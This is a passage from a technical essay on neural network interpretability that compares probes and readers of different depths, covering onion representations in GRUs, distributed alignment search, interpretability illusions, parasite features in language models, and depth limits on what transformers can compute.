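A short proof shows why a longer retrained reader extracts at least as much as a shorter one. Let $\mathcal{V}_k$ be the set of predictors that pass a hidden state through $k$ residual blocks, with any weights, and then through a linear readout that assigns probabilities to the answers. Take any predictor in $\mathcal{V}_{k-1}$ and insert one more block before its readout, with all output weights set to zero. The new block adds nothing to the stream, so the predictions stay the same, and the longer predictor belongs to $\mathcal{V}_k$. Hence $\mathcal{V}_{k-1} \subseteq \mathcal{V}_k$. The best loss over a larger set can't be higher, so

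$$H_{\mathcal{V}_k}(A \mid R) \le H_{\mathcal{V}_{k-1}}(A \mid R).$$

V-information also depends on the best loss without the hidden state. This loss is the same for every reader length if the readout has an adjustable constant for each answer. Even the shortest reader can then match the base rates, which gives a loss of $H(A)$, and a longer reader can't do better without the hidden state. Therefore $I_{\mathcal{V}_k}(R \to A) \ge I_{\mathcal{V}_{k-1}}(R \to A)$.

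Measured values may still fall as the reader grows, because longer readers are harder to train. A reader that uses attention to access every position may also find the variable outside the state under study. For example, a reader that starts from "counter" in "The keys next to the counter" could get the grammatical number from "keys". To learn what one hidden state encodes, an analyst has to withhold the others, or change only that state and see whether the reader's output changes.

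The argument fails for frozen weights, because the analyst can't set a frozen block to add nothing. Let the second number in a state be 1 for plural and 0 for singular, with both equally likely. A linear readout gets 1 bit from it. If the next block reads the number and subtracts it, leaving 0, a linear readout after that block gets 0 bits unless the block has also written the information elsewhere. The score can also recover after a further layer, as it does for the country feature in the BlueDot network. An analyst who read that network's first hidden layer through one frozen layer would reject the feature, but would accept it using zero or two frozen layers.

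### Three digits in one number

Some codes take many more neurons to read in one layer than in several. Suppose a hidden state stores the digits 7, 3 and 5 in a single number, $t = 0.735$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, its first digit changes 9 times, its second 99 times and its third 999 times. Each ReLU neuron adds one bend to the output, and each change of digit is an almost vertical jump that needs two bends, so one layer needs about 2 × 999 = 1,998 neurons to output the third digit.

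A chain of blocks can read the digits one at a time. The first block uses 18 neurons to find the 7 and one more to rescale $t$, so that the stream holds 10 × 0.735 − 7 = 0.35. The second finds the 3 in the same way and leaves 10 × 0.35 − 3 = 0.5, from which the third reads the 5. The three blocks need fewer than 60 neurons in total. General theorems about network depth describe similar reductions in neuron count.

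How much a single layer has to compute depends on what counts as an answer. To output the digit itself, the layer needs a step for every change in the digit. If it only has to give the right digit the highest of ten scores, it can use a sawtooth that rises steadily from 0 to 10 and drops back whenever the digit returns to 0. The sawtooth for the third digit drops only 99 times.

| Digit | One layer, outputs the digit | One layer, gives the digit the highest score | One digit per block, all blocks together |
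|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 0 | about 20 |
| Second | 198 | 18 | about 40 |
| Third | 1,998 | 198 | about 60 |
| Fourth | 19,998 | 1,998 | about 80 |

A transformer whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions would typically have MLP blocks with 4,096 neurons. One such block could output the third digit but not the fourth. If the answer is instead taken to be the digit with the highest score, the block could also read the fourth digit but not the fifth. So there is a limit to which digits one block can read, but it depends on the block's width and on the form of the answer.

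With a few more blocks, the line between digits that can and can't be read almost disappears. If each block of this width reads three digits at once, then in exact arithmetic two blocks can read the sixth digit and three can read the ninth. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so with three blocks the limit is the number's precision rather than how many digits the blocks can read.

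### Onion representations

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code much like this one in trained networks. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which apply the same small set of weights, called a cell, at every step and carry one hidden state forward. The network receives up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, and then has to repeat them in order. While repeating, it gets each symbol it produces as its next input. Networks with only 64 numbers in their hidden state repeat 97% of sequences correctly.

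The small networks appear to use one direction per symbol and to indicate the symbol's position by magnitude. Giving each combination of symbol and position its own direction would require fitting close to 300 directions into those 64 numbers. As a sequence comes in, the gates that admit new information gradually close, so each symbol is added with a smaller magnitude than the last.

In a simplified version that Csordás and colleagues built, each scale is 0.4 times the one before. If $a$ is (1, 0) and $b$ is (0, 1), the sequence $a, b, a$ becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4). The component for $a$ is largest, so the network outputs $a$. It then receives $a$ as input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.16, 0.4). Now the component for $b$ is largest, so the network outputs $b$ and subtracts 0.4 times $b$. This leaves (0.16, 0), which gives the last $a$. Csordás and colleagues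 call these states onion representations, because each step peels off a layer. No direction isolates the first symbol or the third, since both contribute to the 1.16.

The evidence for the code comes partly from attempts to change one symbol in the stored sequence. With a hidden state of 64 numbers, swapping a separate linear subspace for each position never produced the intended output, and swapping subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols did so 1% of the time. Subtracting a symbol's vector, scaled for its position, and adding another symbol's vector at the same scale worked 87% of the time. This fell to 21% when Csordás and colleagues held two of the scaling parameters constant.

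The success of this intervention alone doesn't prove that a network uses the onion code, because it also works 94% of the time in networks with hidden states of 1,024 numbers, where the linear swap works every time. Csordás and colleagues think a flexible enough scaling can imitate the way these large networks store positions. The failure of the linear methods in the small networks is therefore an important part of the evidence that those networks use the onion code.

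They also trained several readers to recover the sequence from the hidden state at the end of the input. The last column covers networks that never received their own outputs as input while repeating it.

| Reader | 64 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 64 numbers, trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
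| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear and MLP readers have to produce the whole sequence at once. They almost always fail for the small networks in the first column, although a wide enough MLP could in principle succeed, as in the digit example. One step of the original network reads only the first symbol, while running the same cell for nine steps reads up to nine. The hidden state therefore encodes only the first symbol if the reader is a single step, but all of them if the reader is the whole unrolled network, even though the weights are the same.

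A retrained GRU without feedback reaches only 0.25, so extra steps alone aren't enough. Feedback probably helps because choosing a symbol removes the noise. The output classifier picks one of 30 symbols, and the next step receives an exact copy of that symbol to subtract. A reader that can handle the onion code therefore has to include the path from the output back to the input. Language models have the same kind of loop when they write text, since each word they produce becomes part of their input.

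The last column is the best evidence here for matching the reader to the network. Networks of the same size, trained on the same task but without feedback, learned codes that a linear reader could mostly decode. The form of the encoding depended on what the later computation could read. A test that uses only a linear readout or a single MLP would therefore give correct results for the networks without feedback but not for those with it.

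These are small networks on an artificial task, and the onion code gives access to symbols only in order or in reverse order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop something similar, because transformers also have to fit many features into a limited stream, but they didn't test this. The GRUs learned the code easily in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, even though a single bfloat16 number can take only 128 values between 0.5 and 1, too few for three digits. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the GRUs spread the code over many numbers with some redundancy.

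### How many blocks to allow

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, proposed in 1990 that information is explicit when it is quickly available to the system that uses it. If each block counts as one unit of time, a limit on $k$ is one way to make "quickly" precise for a neural network, but this doesn't settle what the limit should be.

An analyst could limit the reader in advance to a fixed number of blocks, such as three. The common linear probe amounts to a limit of zero blocks. A fixed limit is easy to apply and stops the analyst from adding blocks until the reader succeeds. But three blocks are an eighth of GPT-2 small, which has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and a much smaller part of a model with 96 layers. If the limit were a fixed fraction of the network, information stored in the same code would count as encoded in a deep model but not in a shallow one. The unit is also arbitrary, since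 an attention block and an MLP block together could count as one step or two.

Another possibility is to report the smallest $k$ that succeeds. This avoids choosing a bound and measures how hard a variable is to read. With blocks that read one digit each, the three digits in 0.735 would score 1, 2 and 3. With blocks of 4,096 neurons, all three would score 1, so the score partly depends on the width of the blocks. The analyst also has to decide what accuracy counts as success. Csordás and colleagues' GRU without feedback recovers a quarter of the sequences, which could count as a partial success or a failure. For a frozen reader, the smallest $k$ may mislead, because the variable may disappear again one block later. A low score also doesn't show that an encoding is genuine, since the gerrymandered variable of primality can score 1.

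The third option is to plot the score against $k$, which keeps the information that the other two rules discard. The curve can show whether a variable becomes readable suddenly or gradually and, for frozen readers, whether later blocks overwrite it. The analyst can also compare it with the curve for a control variable, such as random labels. If a retrained reader needs one block for the real variable and six for the control, that difference is more informative than either score alone. However, the analyst has to train a reader at every length, and the result still depends on the width of the blocks and the amount of training.

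A curve is probably the best way to report such a test, but two researchers could agree on every point of it and still disagree about whether the variable is encoded, because one requires success within two blocks and the other within ten. For a given hidden state in a given network, only the two ends of the curve are fixed without such a choice: $k = 0$, where only the readout is left, and the point where all the remaining blocks are included.

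## Everything up to the output as the reader

If the reader includes every remaining block, nobody has to choose how many blocks to include. Distributed alignment search already works this way, because it evaluates a swap only by the network's final output.

### Training an alignment map against the output

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method with a tiny network that computes "and". Its two inputs are each 0 or 1. The hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs True if the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. The algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines the two.

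With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the hidden states are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). If the algorithm takes its first variable from the source, both variables are true and the answer is True. But copying the first neuron from the source into the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network answers False. Each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the hidden states back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when rotated forward again. The sum is 1.88, and the network answers True.

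Here we know the right rotation because we know the weights. In a trained network, distributed alignment search has to find it:

1. The analyst picks a layer, a token position and a number of coordinates $k$ for the variable, and starts from a random rotation $R$.
2. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the analyst runs the algorithm on $b$ with the variable's value taken from $s$. This gives a target answer $y$.
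3. The network computes the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$. The method rotates both, replaces the base's first $k$ coordinates with the source's, and rotates back.
4. The remaining network $F$ runs on the resulting state $h'$ and gives each possible answer a probability.
5. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the target answer more probable, and leaves the network's weights alone.

In symbols, if $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero,

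$$h' = R^\top \left( P R h_s + (I - P) R h_b \right), \qquad L(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log F[h'](y).$$

A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives the target answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The gradient travels from the output back through every later block before it reaches the rotation $R$. The loss doesn't depend on which of those blocks reads the change. The analyst has to choose $k$ by trial and error, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a mask learned along with the rotation.

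Geiger and colleagues applied this to a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons that solves the task with two pairs of shapes. The table gives the IIA at each layer on the training data, for the best of three runs. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches, and whether the second does | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
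| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which shape comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

After the first layer, the remaining network responds to the two matches exactly as the algorithm does. Two layers later it no longer does, presumably because the network has already combined the matches into its answer. The rotation matters, since a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60.

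### What the long reader catches

The main argument for this reader is that it doesn't exclude a variable just because the network uses it late or in several steps. A swap at layer 2 can change the verb even if no block reads the subject's number until layer 10. It also covers the chain of attention heads in GPT-2 small and the onion code, which both need several steps. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance where the network reads the variable.

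Treating the whole remaining network as the reader also ties encoding to behaviour. Safety researchers usually want to know how a variable affects the model's answers, so a response in the next block that never reaches the output may not matter to them. But each test measures the output on only one task, so a test on verbs won't find a variable that the model uses only to choose pronouns.

A less obvious problem is that a long reader can do part of the computation itself. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word, as in "talking to someone in a taxi", which entails "talking to someone in a car". At layer 9 of 12, swapping 256 coordinates gave an IIA of 1.00 for the yes-or-no variable of whether the first word entails the second. They then trained a second rotation inside those 256 coordinates to isolate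 the identity of the first word alone, and this succeeded 98% of the time. The coordinates that seemed to store the relation between the words stored the two words themselves, which suggests that the layers after 9 work out the relation.

The same check on the network for shapes scored 0.51, so this network does store whether a pair matches rather than the shapes themselves. Both variables get a perfect score when the reader is the whole remaining network. A one-block reader might distinguish them if one block is too small to compute which words entail which. Geiger and colleagues instead distinguished them by testing a second algorithm on the same coordinates.

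### Sparse autoencoders trained for the output

The same choice of reader arises outside causal abstraction, in training sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. It is usually trained locally, to reproduce the hidden state regardless of how later layers use it. End-to-end training instead inserts the reproduced state into the model, runs the rest of the network, and penalizes changes in the output probabilities.

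Suppose a hidden state is (10, 1), the remaining network uses only the second number, and the autoencoder can keep only one of the two. Keeping the first number leaves a squared error of 1, while keeping the second leaves an error of 100. Local training minimizes this error, so it keeps the first number and loses the one the network uses. End-to-end training keeps the second number because the network's output depends on it.

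Matching only the output does not constrain how the later layers compute it. Suppose the next layer normally produces (3, 1) and the output is the sum, 4. A reproduced state that leads to (1, 3) gives the same output, so end-to-end training does not penalize the difference. A third objective also compares the later layers' hidden states with the originals, which here adds a squared error of 8. This objective is a compromise between a reader judged only by its output and one checked at each step.

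*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) compares the three objectives. Autoencoders trained for the output needed fewer active features to preserve the same amount of the model's performance. Some of that advantage is expected, because they were trained on the output and performance is also measured there. Still, the result suggests that local training uses features to represent variation that matters little to the output.

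### A direction that works without being used

Arbitrary non-linear alignment maps can match almost anything. Sutter and colleagues used them to reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% even on untrained language models. But the wrong variable can also pass the test when the map is linear and the whole remaining network is the reader.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example network. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always $x$. Only the third number carries $x$ to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no outgoing weight, so it is *disconnected*. The second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

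Let the base be 1 and the source 5, with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now swap along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The states differ by 4 in the first number, and the swap spreads that difference over both, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves exactly as if we had swapped $x$. The difference came from a number that the network ignores, and it took effect through one that never changes. (The network can't produce the state (3, 2, 1) from any input, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up in its own right.)

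Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the heads that pass on the repeated name's position and the heads that copy the other name, but it contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that carries the position, first in the MLP's 3,072 neurons and separately in the residual stream after layer 8.

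They then split each direction into two parts. For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the block's output weights map to zero. Those weights map 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. The table shows how much each swap reduces the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model tends to favour the wrong name.

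| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

Replacing the MLP state only along the learned direction removes nearly half the preference, although replacing the entire state slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the model can hardly have learned to store the position there.

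In the residual stream, by contrast, they found no directions disconnected from the later layers, because the later attention heads together read from every direction. Treating everything after layer 8 as the reader therefore gave no useful answer. They instead used a much smaller reader, taken from an earlier study of the circuit: the three attention heads in layers 9 and 10 that copy the name, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The learned direction lies mostly within what these heads read, and it is close to the direction that most changes where they attend (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). This one-step reader thus confirmed a direction that had already passed the test with the whole remaining network as the reader.

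They report a starker version of the illusion in GPT-2 XL. Intervening on a learned direction in an MLP can make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed, and replacing the whole MLP state barely changes the answer. They link this to the known puzzle that small changes to an MLP's weights can rewrite a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Many such edits are nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction, and that intervention fails almost completely without the direction's disconnected part.

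### Whether the illusion is one

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. According to Sutter and colleagues in *Parasite Features*, Wu et al. argued that a network may genuinely store a variable along a direction that is partly disconnected from later computation, so using the disconnected part is not a sign of a mistake.

For example, suppose an early layer writes (1, 1) for plural and (−1, −1) for singular, and the next layer reads only the second number. The natural direction for this variable is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which accurately describes what the early layer writes even though half of it is disconnected. Swapping only the second number works just as well as swapping along the whole direction, because the second number also differs between singular and plural. In GPT-2's MLP, however, the connected part varies much less between inputs than the disconnected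 part, and swapping it alone has less than a third of the effect. The reply is right that a disconnected part proves nothing by itself, but the loss of most of the effect still needs an explanation.

The small network gives the reply more support. For any direction $d$ of length 1, a swap changes the output by

$$(w_{\text{in}} \cdot d)(w_{\text{out}} \cdot d)$$

for each unit of difference between source and base, where $w_{\text{in}} = (1, 0, 1)$ and $w_{\text{out}} = (0, 2, 1)$. For the third number alone this is 1 × 1 = 1. For $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ it is also 1. For the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, it is −1. So the hidden state contains two directions that each carry the full signal and one that cancels it. Rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the first two without changing what the network computes. Makelov and colleagues accept that, in this example, calling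 one direction faithful and the other illusory is artificial. They argue that real transformers are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with the residual stream that bypasses it. That is a good argument if MLP blocks are natural units of the network, which most interpretability research assumes.

An analyst could have caught the illusion in GPT-2 by watching the next step, depending on the check used. The step after the MLP's neurons is the multiplication by its output weights. In the unmodified model, the block's output separates the two name orders only weakly, which exposes the problem. But if the analyst performs the swap and checks whether the block's output changes, the direction looks better, because the swap activates the dormant part and so changes the output. In the small network, the next step is the whole remaining network, so shortening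 the reader can't help.

### When a part does more than the whole

Oddly, one direction in the MLP result had more effect than the complete state that contains it. This is common. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that on CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole hidden state. Many researchers would take the higher score to mean that the method has isolated the variable more cleanly.

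Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network above, the three directions have effects of 1, 1 and −1, and replacing the whole state has an effect of 1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposite effect. The largest effect of any single direction in that network is $(\sqrt{10} + 1)/2$, or about 2.08. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along this direction moves the output from 1 to about 9.3, while the source itself would give 5.

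The cross-entropy loss of distributed alignment search favours such directions because it always rewards a more confident answer. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method on the *readout*, the last hidden state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the learned direction shifted the log odds of "terrible" over "great" three times as far as changing a film review from positive to negative did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they replaced the loss with a squared error whose target was the effect of changing the input, the learned effect came close to that target in all fourteen models they tried.

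Only a rescaling and a linear map follow the readout, so the reader here is about as short as possible, yet the excess still appears. It comes largely from the training objective, so a short reader with the same loss would also produce it. Inside the network, the method also had a larger effect than the whole-state swap at most sites, including some where the swap had no significant effect.

Swapping the whole state requires no training, which makes it a useful reference for any learned direction. But it isn't a test for illusions, because even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole-state swap in GPT-2's residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). IIA can hide this difference because it only records which answer wins. If the whole-state swap changes the answer, a direction three times as strong gets the same score.

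### Parasite features

In the illusion of Makelov and colleagues, the unused direction and the dormant one both concern the same variable. The thought experiment from *Parasite Features*, where a neuron for the subject's gender comes to control whether a verb is singular or plural, joins two different variables. The direction that steers the verb is one that the model normally uses. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, and prove that a linear map can find one under three conditions:

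- Along one direction, the *steering direction*, the model gives one answer beyond a certain threshold and the other answer beyond the opposite threshold.
- Along another direction, the *discriminative direction*, the hidden states fall into two groups, separated by a margin.
- The two directions aren't parallel, and the groups are tight enough compared with the distance between them.

The map takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a factor, and adds the result along the steering direction. The third condition ensures that a suitable factor exists. Suppose masculine subjects lie between −1.1 and −0.9 on the gender direction and feminine subjects between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose also that all the sentences lie between −3 and −2 on the number direction, where the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1.

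A swap between genders must move even a sentence at −3 past 1, a shift of more than 4. The two genders' values differ by at least 1.8, so the factor must be more than 4/1.8, or about 2.2. A swap within one gender must leave the verb unchanged, so a sentence at −2 must move by less than 1. Values within one gender differ by at most 0.2, so the factor must be below 5. A factor of 3 satisfies both conditions. Copying a feminine source into a masculine base then makes the verb plural every time, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. This holds even if gender affects other outputs, and the model may well use it to choose between "he" and "she".

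Rotations are safer because they can't scale up a difference. In this example, a rotation that mixes the two directions equally moves the number coordinate by only about half the difference in gender, or 1, which is too little. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the groups to be further apart than the whole range the steering direction has to cover. So rotations can still find parasites if the discriminative direction is strong enough.

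#### Gender and verbs in Pythia-1b

Sutter and colleagues tested the construction on Pythia-1b, an open language model with no added neuron. They paired sentences that differ in the subject's gender, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and trained an alignment map to make the verb plural when the source was feminine. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, and the swap replaced one of those coordinates. They trained the map on 400 pairs, with the model's weights frozen, and tested it on another 50.

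The map gave gender strong control over the verb at several layers. To see how, they moved test sentences at the most effective layer to points all over the plane of the two coordinates and recorded which verb the model preferred at each. The real sentences formed a masculine group and a feminine group along one diagonal, in a region where the preference didn't change. The regions for singular and plural verbs lay at opposite ends of the other diagonal. When they trained the same kind of map on grammatical number, which the model does use, the singular and plural sentences lay inside the regions for their own verbs.

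The result holds in more than one model. In Qwen2-1.5b, the map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 at the best layer, and a plain rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, a rotation did as well as the more flexible map, multiplying the odds by about 12, so the rotation may also have found a parasite, although Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

In another experiment, they trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B to make the topic of a review control its sentiment. Copying from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" was supposed to make the model call the review negative. On new sentences, such swaps made the intended answer 37 times more probable relative to the other answer. Swaps between two reviews on the same topic also had some effect, so this match was less exact.

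#### The carry in Llama-3.1-8B

No researcher would propose that gender controls verbs, so those parasites can't mislead anyone. The carry in two-digit addition is a more serious case, because an established benchmark lists it as a plausible variable. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add to 11, so the model has to carry a 1. If we copy "no carry" into this problem from 18 + 11 = 29, a model that uses the carry should answer 81.

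Plain rotations fail to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map finds it with high accuracy at layer 20 on 1,000 test problems. This is weak evidence that the model adds 10 when there is a carry and stores the carry in a form that rotations miss. Sutter and colleagues also trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time, even though no sensible algorithm for addition adds 7, for example, when there is a carry.

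The plane also has the geometry of a parasite, with the sentences separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. Deleting the plane, as described earlier, lowers accuracy on addition only to 98.8%. Deleting random planes at the same layer leaves accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than for a typical random plane, but tiny for a variable that about half of all additions depend on.

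Networks can compensate for deletions, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model leaves the plane unused. The test with other numbers is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to a deletion. A parasite also doesn't show that the model has no carry variable, since the model could store one non-linearly somewhere else.

#### What the next block would reveal

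In the thought experiment, the analyst can expose the parasite by testing the gender neuron alone on a frozen next block, because no block reads that neuron. The same test could mislead in Pythia-1b. A block that helps choose pronouns may respond to gender, and an analyst might mistake that response for evidence for the claim about verbs.

Watching the next block during the parasitic swap is no more reliable. The swap also moves the state along the number direction, which the model does use, so a block that reads number would respond as it does to a plural subject. A block that doesn't read number wouldn't respond to the parasitic swap, but it wouldn't respond to a genuine swap of number either.

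A better test changes gender along its own direction and leaves number unchanged. If gender controlled the verb, the verb would change. The analyst can run this test with the whole remaining network as the reader. In Sutter and colleagues' plots, the difference between masculine and feminine sentences lies within a region where the verb preference stays the same. An analyst using a long reader can therefore detect this parasite, provided that the intervention changes only the variable being tested.

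## How much the remaining layers can decode

A reader made of many layers can compute a lot, so using one might lead the analyst to accept encodings that should be rejected. How much it can compute depends on what the analyst can adjust. If the reader is frozen, the analyst can only choose which hidden states to feed into it, but a refitted reader is limited only by what its architecture can express.

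### Refitted layers and the cost of universality

Refitted transformers can, in principle, approximate any continuous function. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* for inputs within fixed bounds, if the network receives each token's position. In their construction, the attention layers give each token a value that depends on the whole sequence, so "rust" gets one value in "The keys rust" and another in "The pipes rust". The MLP layers then turn each value into the required output. *Sampled Transformer for Point Sets* (2023) restates the proof with only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden neurons per block.

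*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) estimates that this construction needs roughly $(1/\epsilon)^m$ attention layers, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error and $m$ is the number of dimensions per token. With ten dimensions and an error of 0.1, that is about ten billion layers. The remaining part of a real network has a few dozen, and refitting its weights doesn't add any. Wider blocks can partly substitute for extra ones, as the digit example showed, but they don't remove every limit.

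### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Suppose a coin is under one of five cups in a row, and a text lists a series of swaps. A person can find the coin by following the swaps one at a time, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A transformer can instead combine swaps in parallel. In the first round it combines each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the five cups. In the second round it combines neighbouring rearrangements in the same way, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

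*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve every problem of this kind, in which a machine with a fixed number of internal states reads a sequence. Under standard conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for all lengths. This limit builds on work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple counting gates can simulate a fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision. Most complexity theorists believe such circuits can't follow the coin through arbitrarily many swaps.

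Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reach a similar limit with a different argument in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). They compare layers to rounds of communication between many computers with limited memory, and show that a constant number of layers is about as powerful as a constant number of rounds. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) applies this result to tasks such as deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. If a conjecture about how many rounds it takes to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of half the size holds, a transformer that solves these tasks needs depth that grows at least as fast as $\log N$, unless its width grows almost in proportion to $N$ or it receives an enormous number of extra blank tokens.

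These results limit how many swaps the remaining layers can follow. Suppose each round of combining swaps takes four layers. Then 32 layers can handle $2^8 = 256$ swaps, while 8 layers can handle only $2^2 = 4$. At the input of a 32-layer model, a refitted reader could find the coin after 200 swaps. After layer 24, the 8 remaining layers could do so only if the earlier layers had already combined most of the swaps. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* reports that the depth its theory requires for following such sequences closely matches the depth at which training succeeds. However, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this field, still treats the link between such theorems and real trained models as a central open problem.

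The variables that interpretability researchers study are usually much easier to compute than the coin's position, and so are many gerrymandered ones. One MLP block can test whether a letter count is prime, so a refitted network would only have to add up the letters in each token first. Limits on depth therefore don't reliably exclude gerrymandered variables.

### The answer becomes readable at the input

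If a variable counts as encoded whenever the refitted remaining network can extract it, the network's final answer counts as encoded before the network has computed anything. When Llama-3.1-8B is given the problem 27 + 64, the input embeddings hold only the tokens of the question. But refitting could leave the model's own weights unchanged, and those give the right answer to 99.1% of two-digit additions. The best weights must do at least as well, so the sum counts as encoded in the embeddings.

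In fact, this test favours early layers in general. Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden states at all positions after layer $\ell$, and let $\mathcal{W}_\ell$ be the set of readers that consist of all the later layers with any weights. Take any reader in $\mathcal{W}_{\ell+1}$ and put the network's own layer $\ell+1$ in front of it. The result is a reader in $\mathcal{W}_\ell$ that makes exactly the same predictions from $h_\ell$. The best loss at the earlier layer is therefore no higher:

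$$H_{\mathcal{W}_\ell}(A \mid h_\ell) \le H_{\mathcal{W}_{\ell+1}}(A \mid h_{\ell+1}).$$

When the reader is all the remaining layers, the V-information about any variable can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, as long as the readout can match the base rates on its own. This is because each layer applied to the hidden state leaves the reader with one fewer layer. The usual finding with a fixed type of probe is the opposite, since a variable is often easier to extract from later layers.

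Freezing the weights doesn't help locate the answer. In an unaltered run, the frozen layers after layer 0, layer 10 and layer 20 all produce the same output, so accuracy on addition would be 99.1% at every layer. Restricting the reader to one token position is more useful. The equals sign has the same embedding in every problem, so a reader that receives only the hidden state at that position can't recover the sum until attention has moved information about the two numbers there.

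### Random layers with a fitted encoding

Even a frozen network can appear to compute many different things, depending on how the analyst encodes its inputs. The earlier neuron, $\text{ReLU}(0.7x + 0.4y - 0.5)$, is an example, although its weights were arbitrary. If we write "true" as $x = 5/7$ for the first variable and $y = 5/4$ for the second, and "false" as 0, each true variable contributes 0.5. The neuron then outputs 0.5 when both are true and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and". If we double the two codes for "true", each true variable contributes 1, and the same weights compute "or" because the neuron is active whenever at least one variable is true.

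Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested this idea on whole transformers in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They gave small models random weights, froze all the attention and MLP blocks, and trained only the embeddings and the final readout. The models had two layers and faced four tasks:

- adding two numbers modulo 199, where 150 + 60 gives 11;
- finding a marker's earlier occurrence in a sequence and returning the value that followed it;
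- adding two ten-digit numbers;
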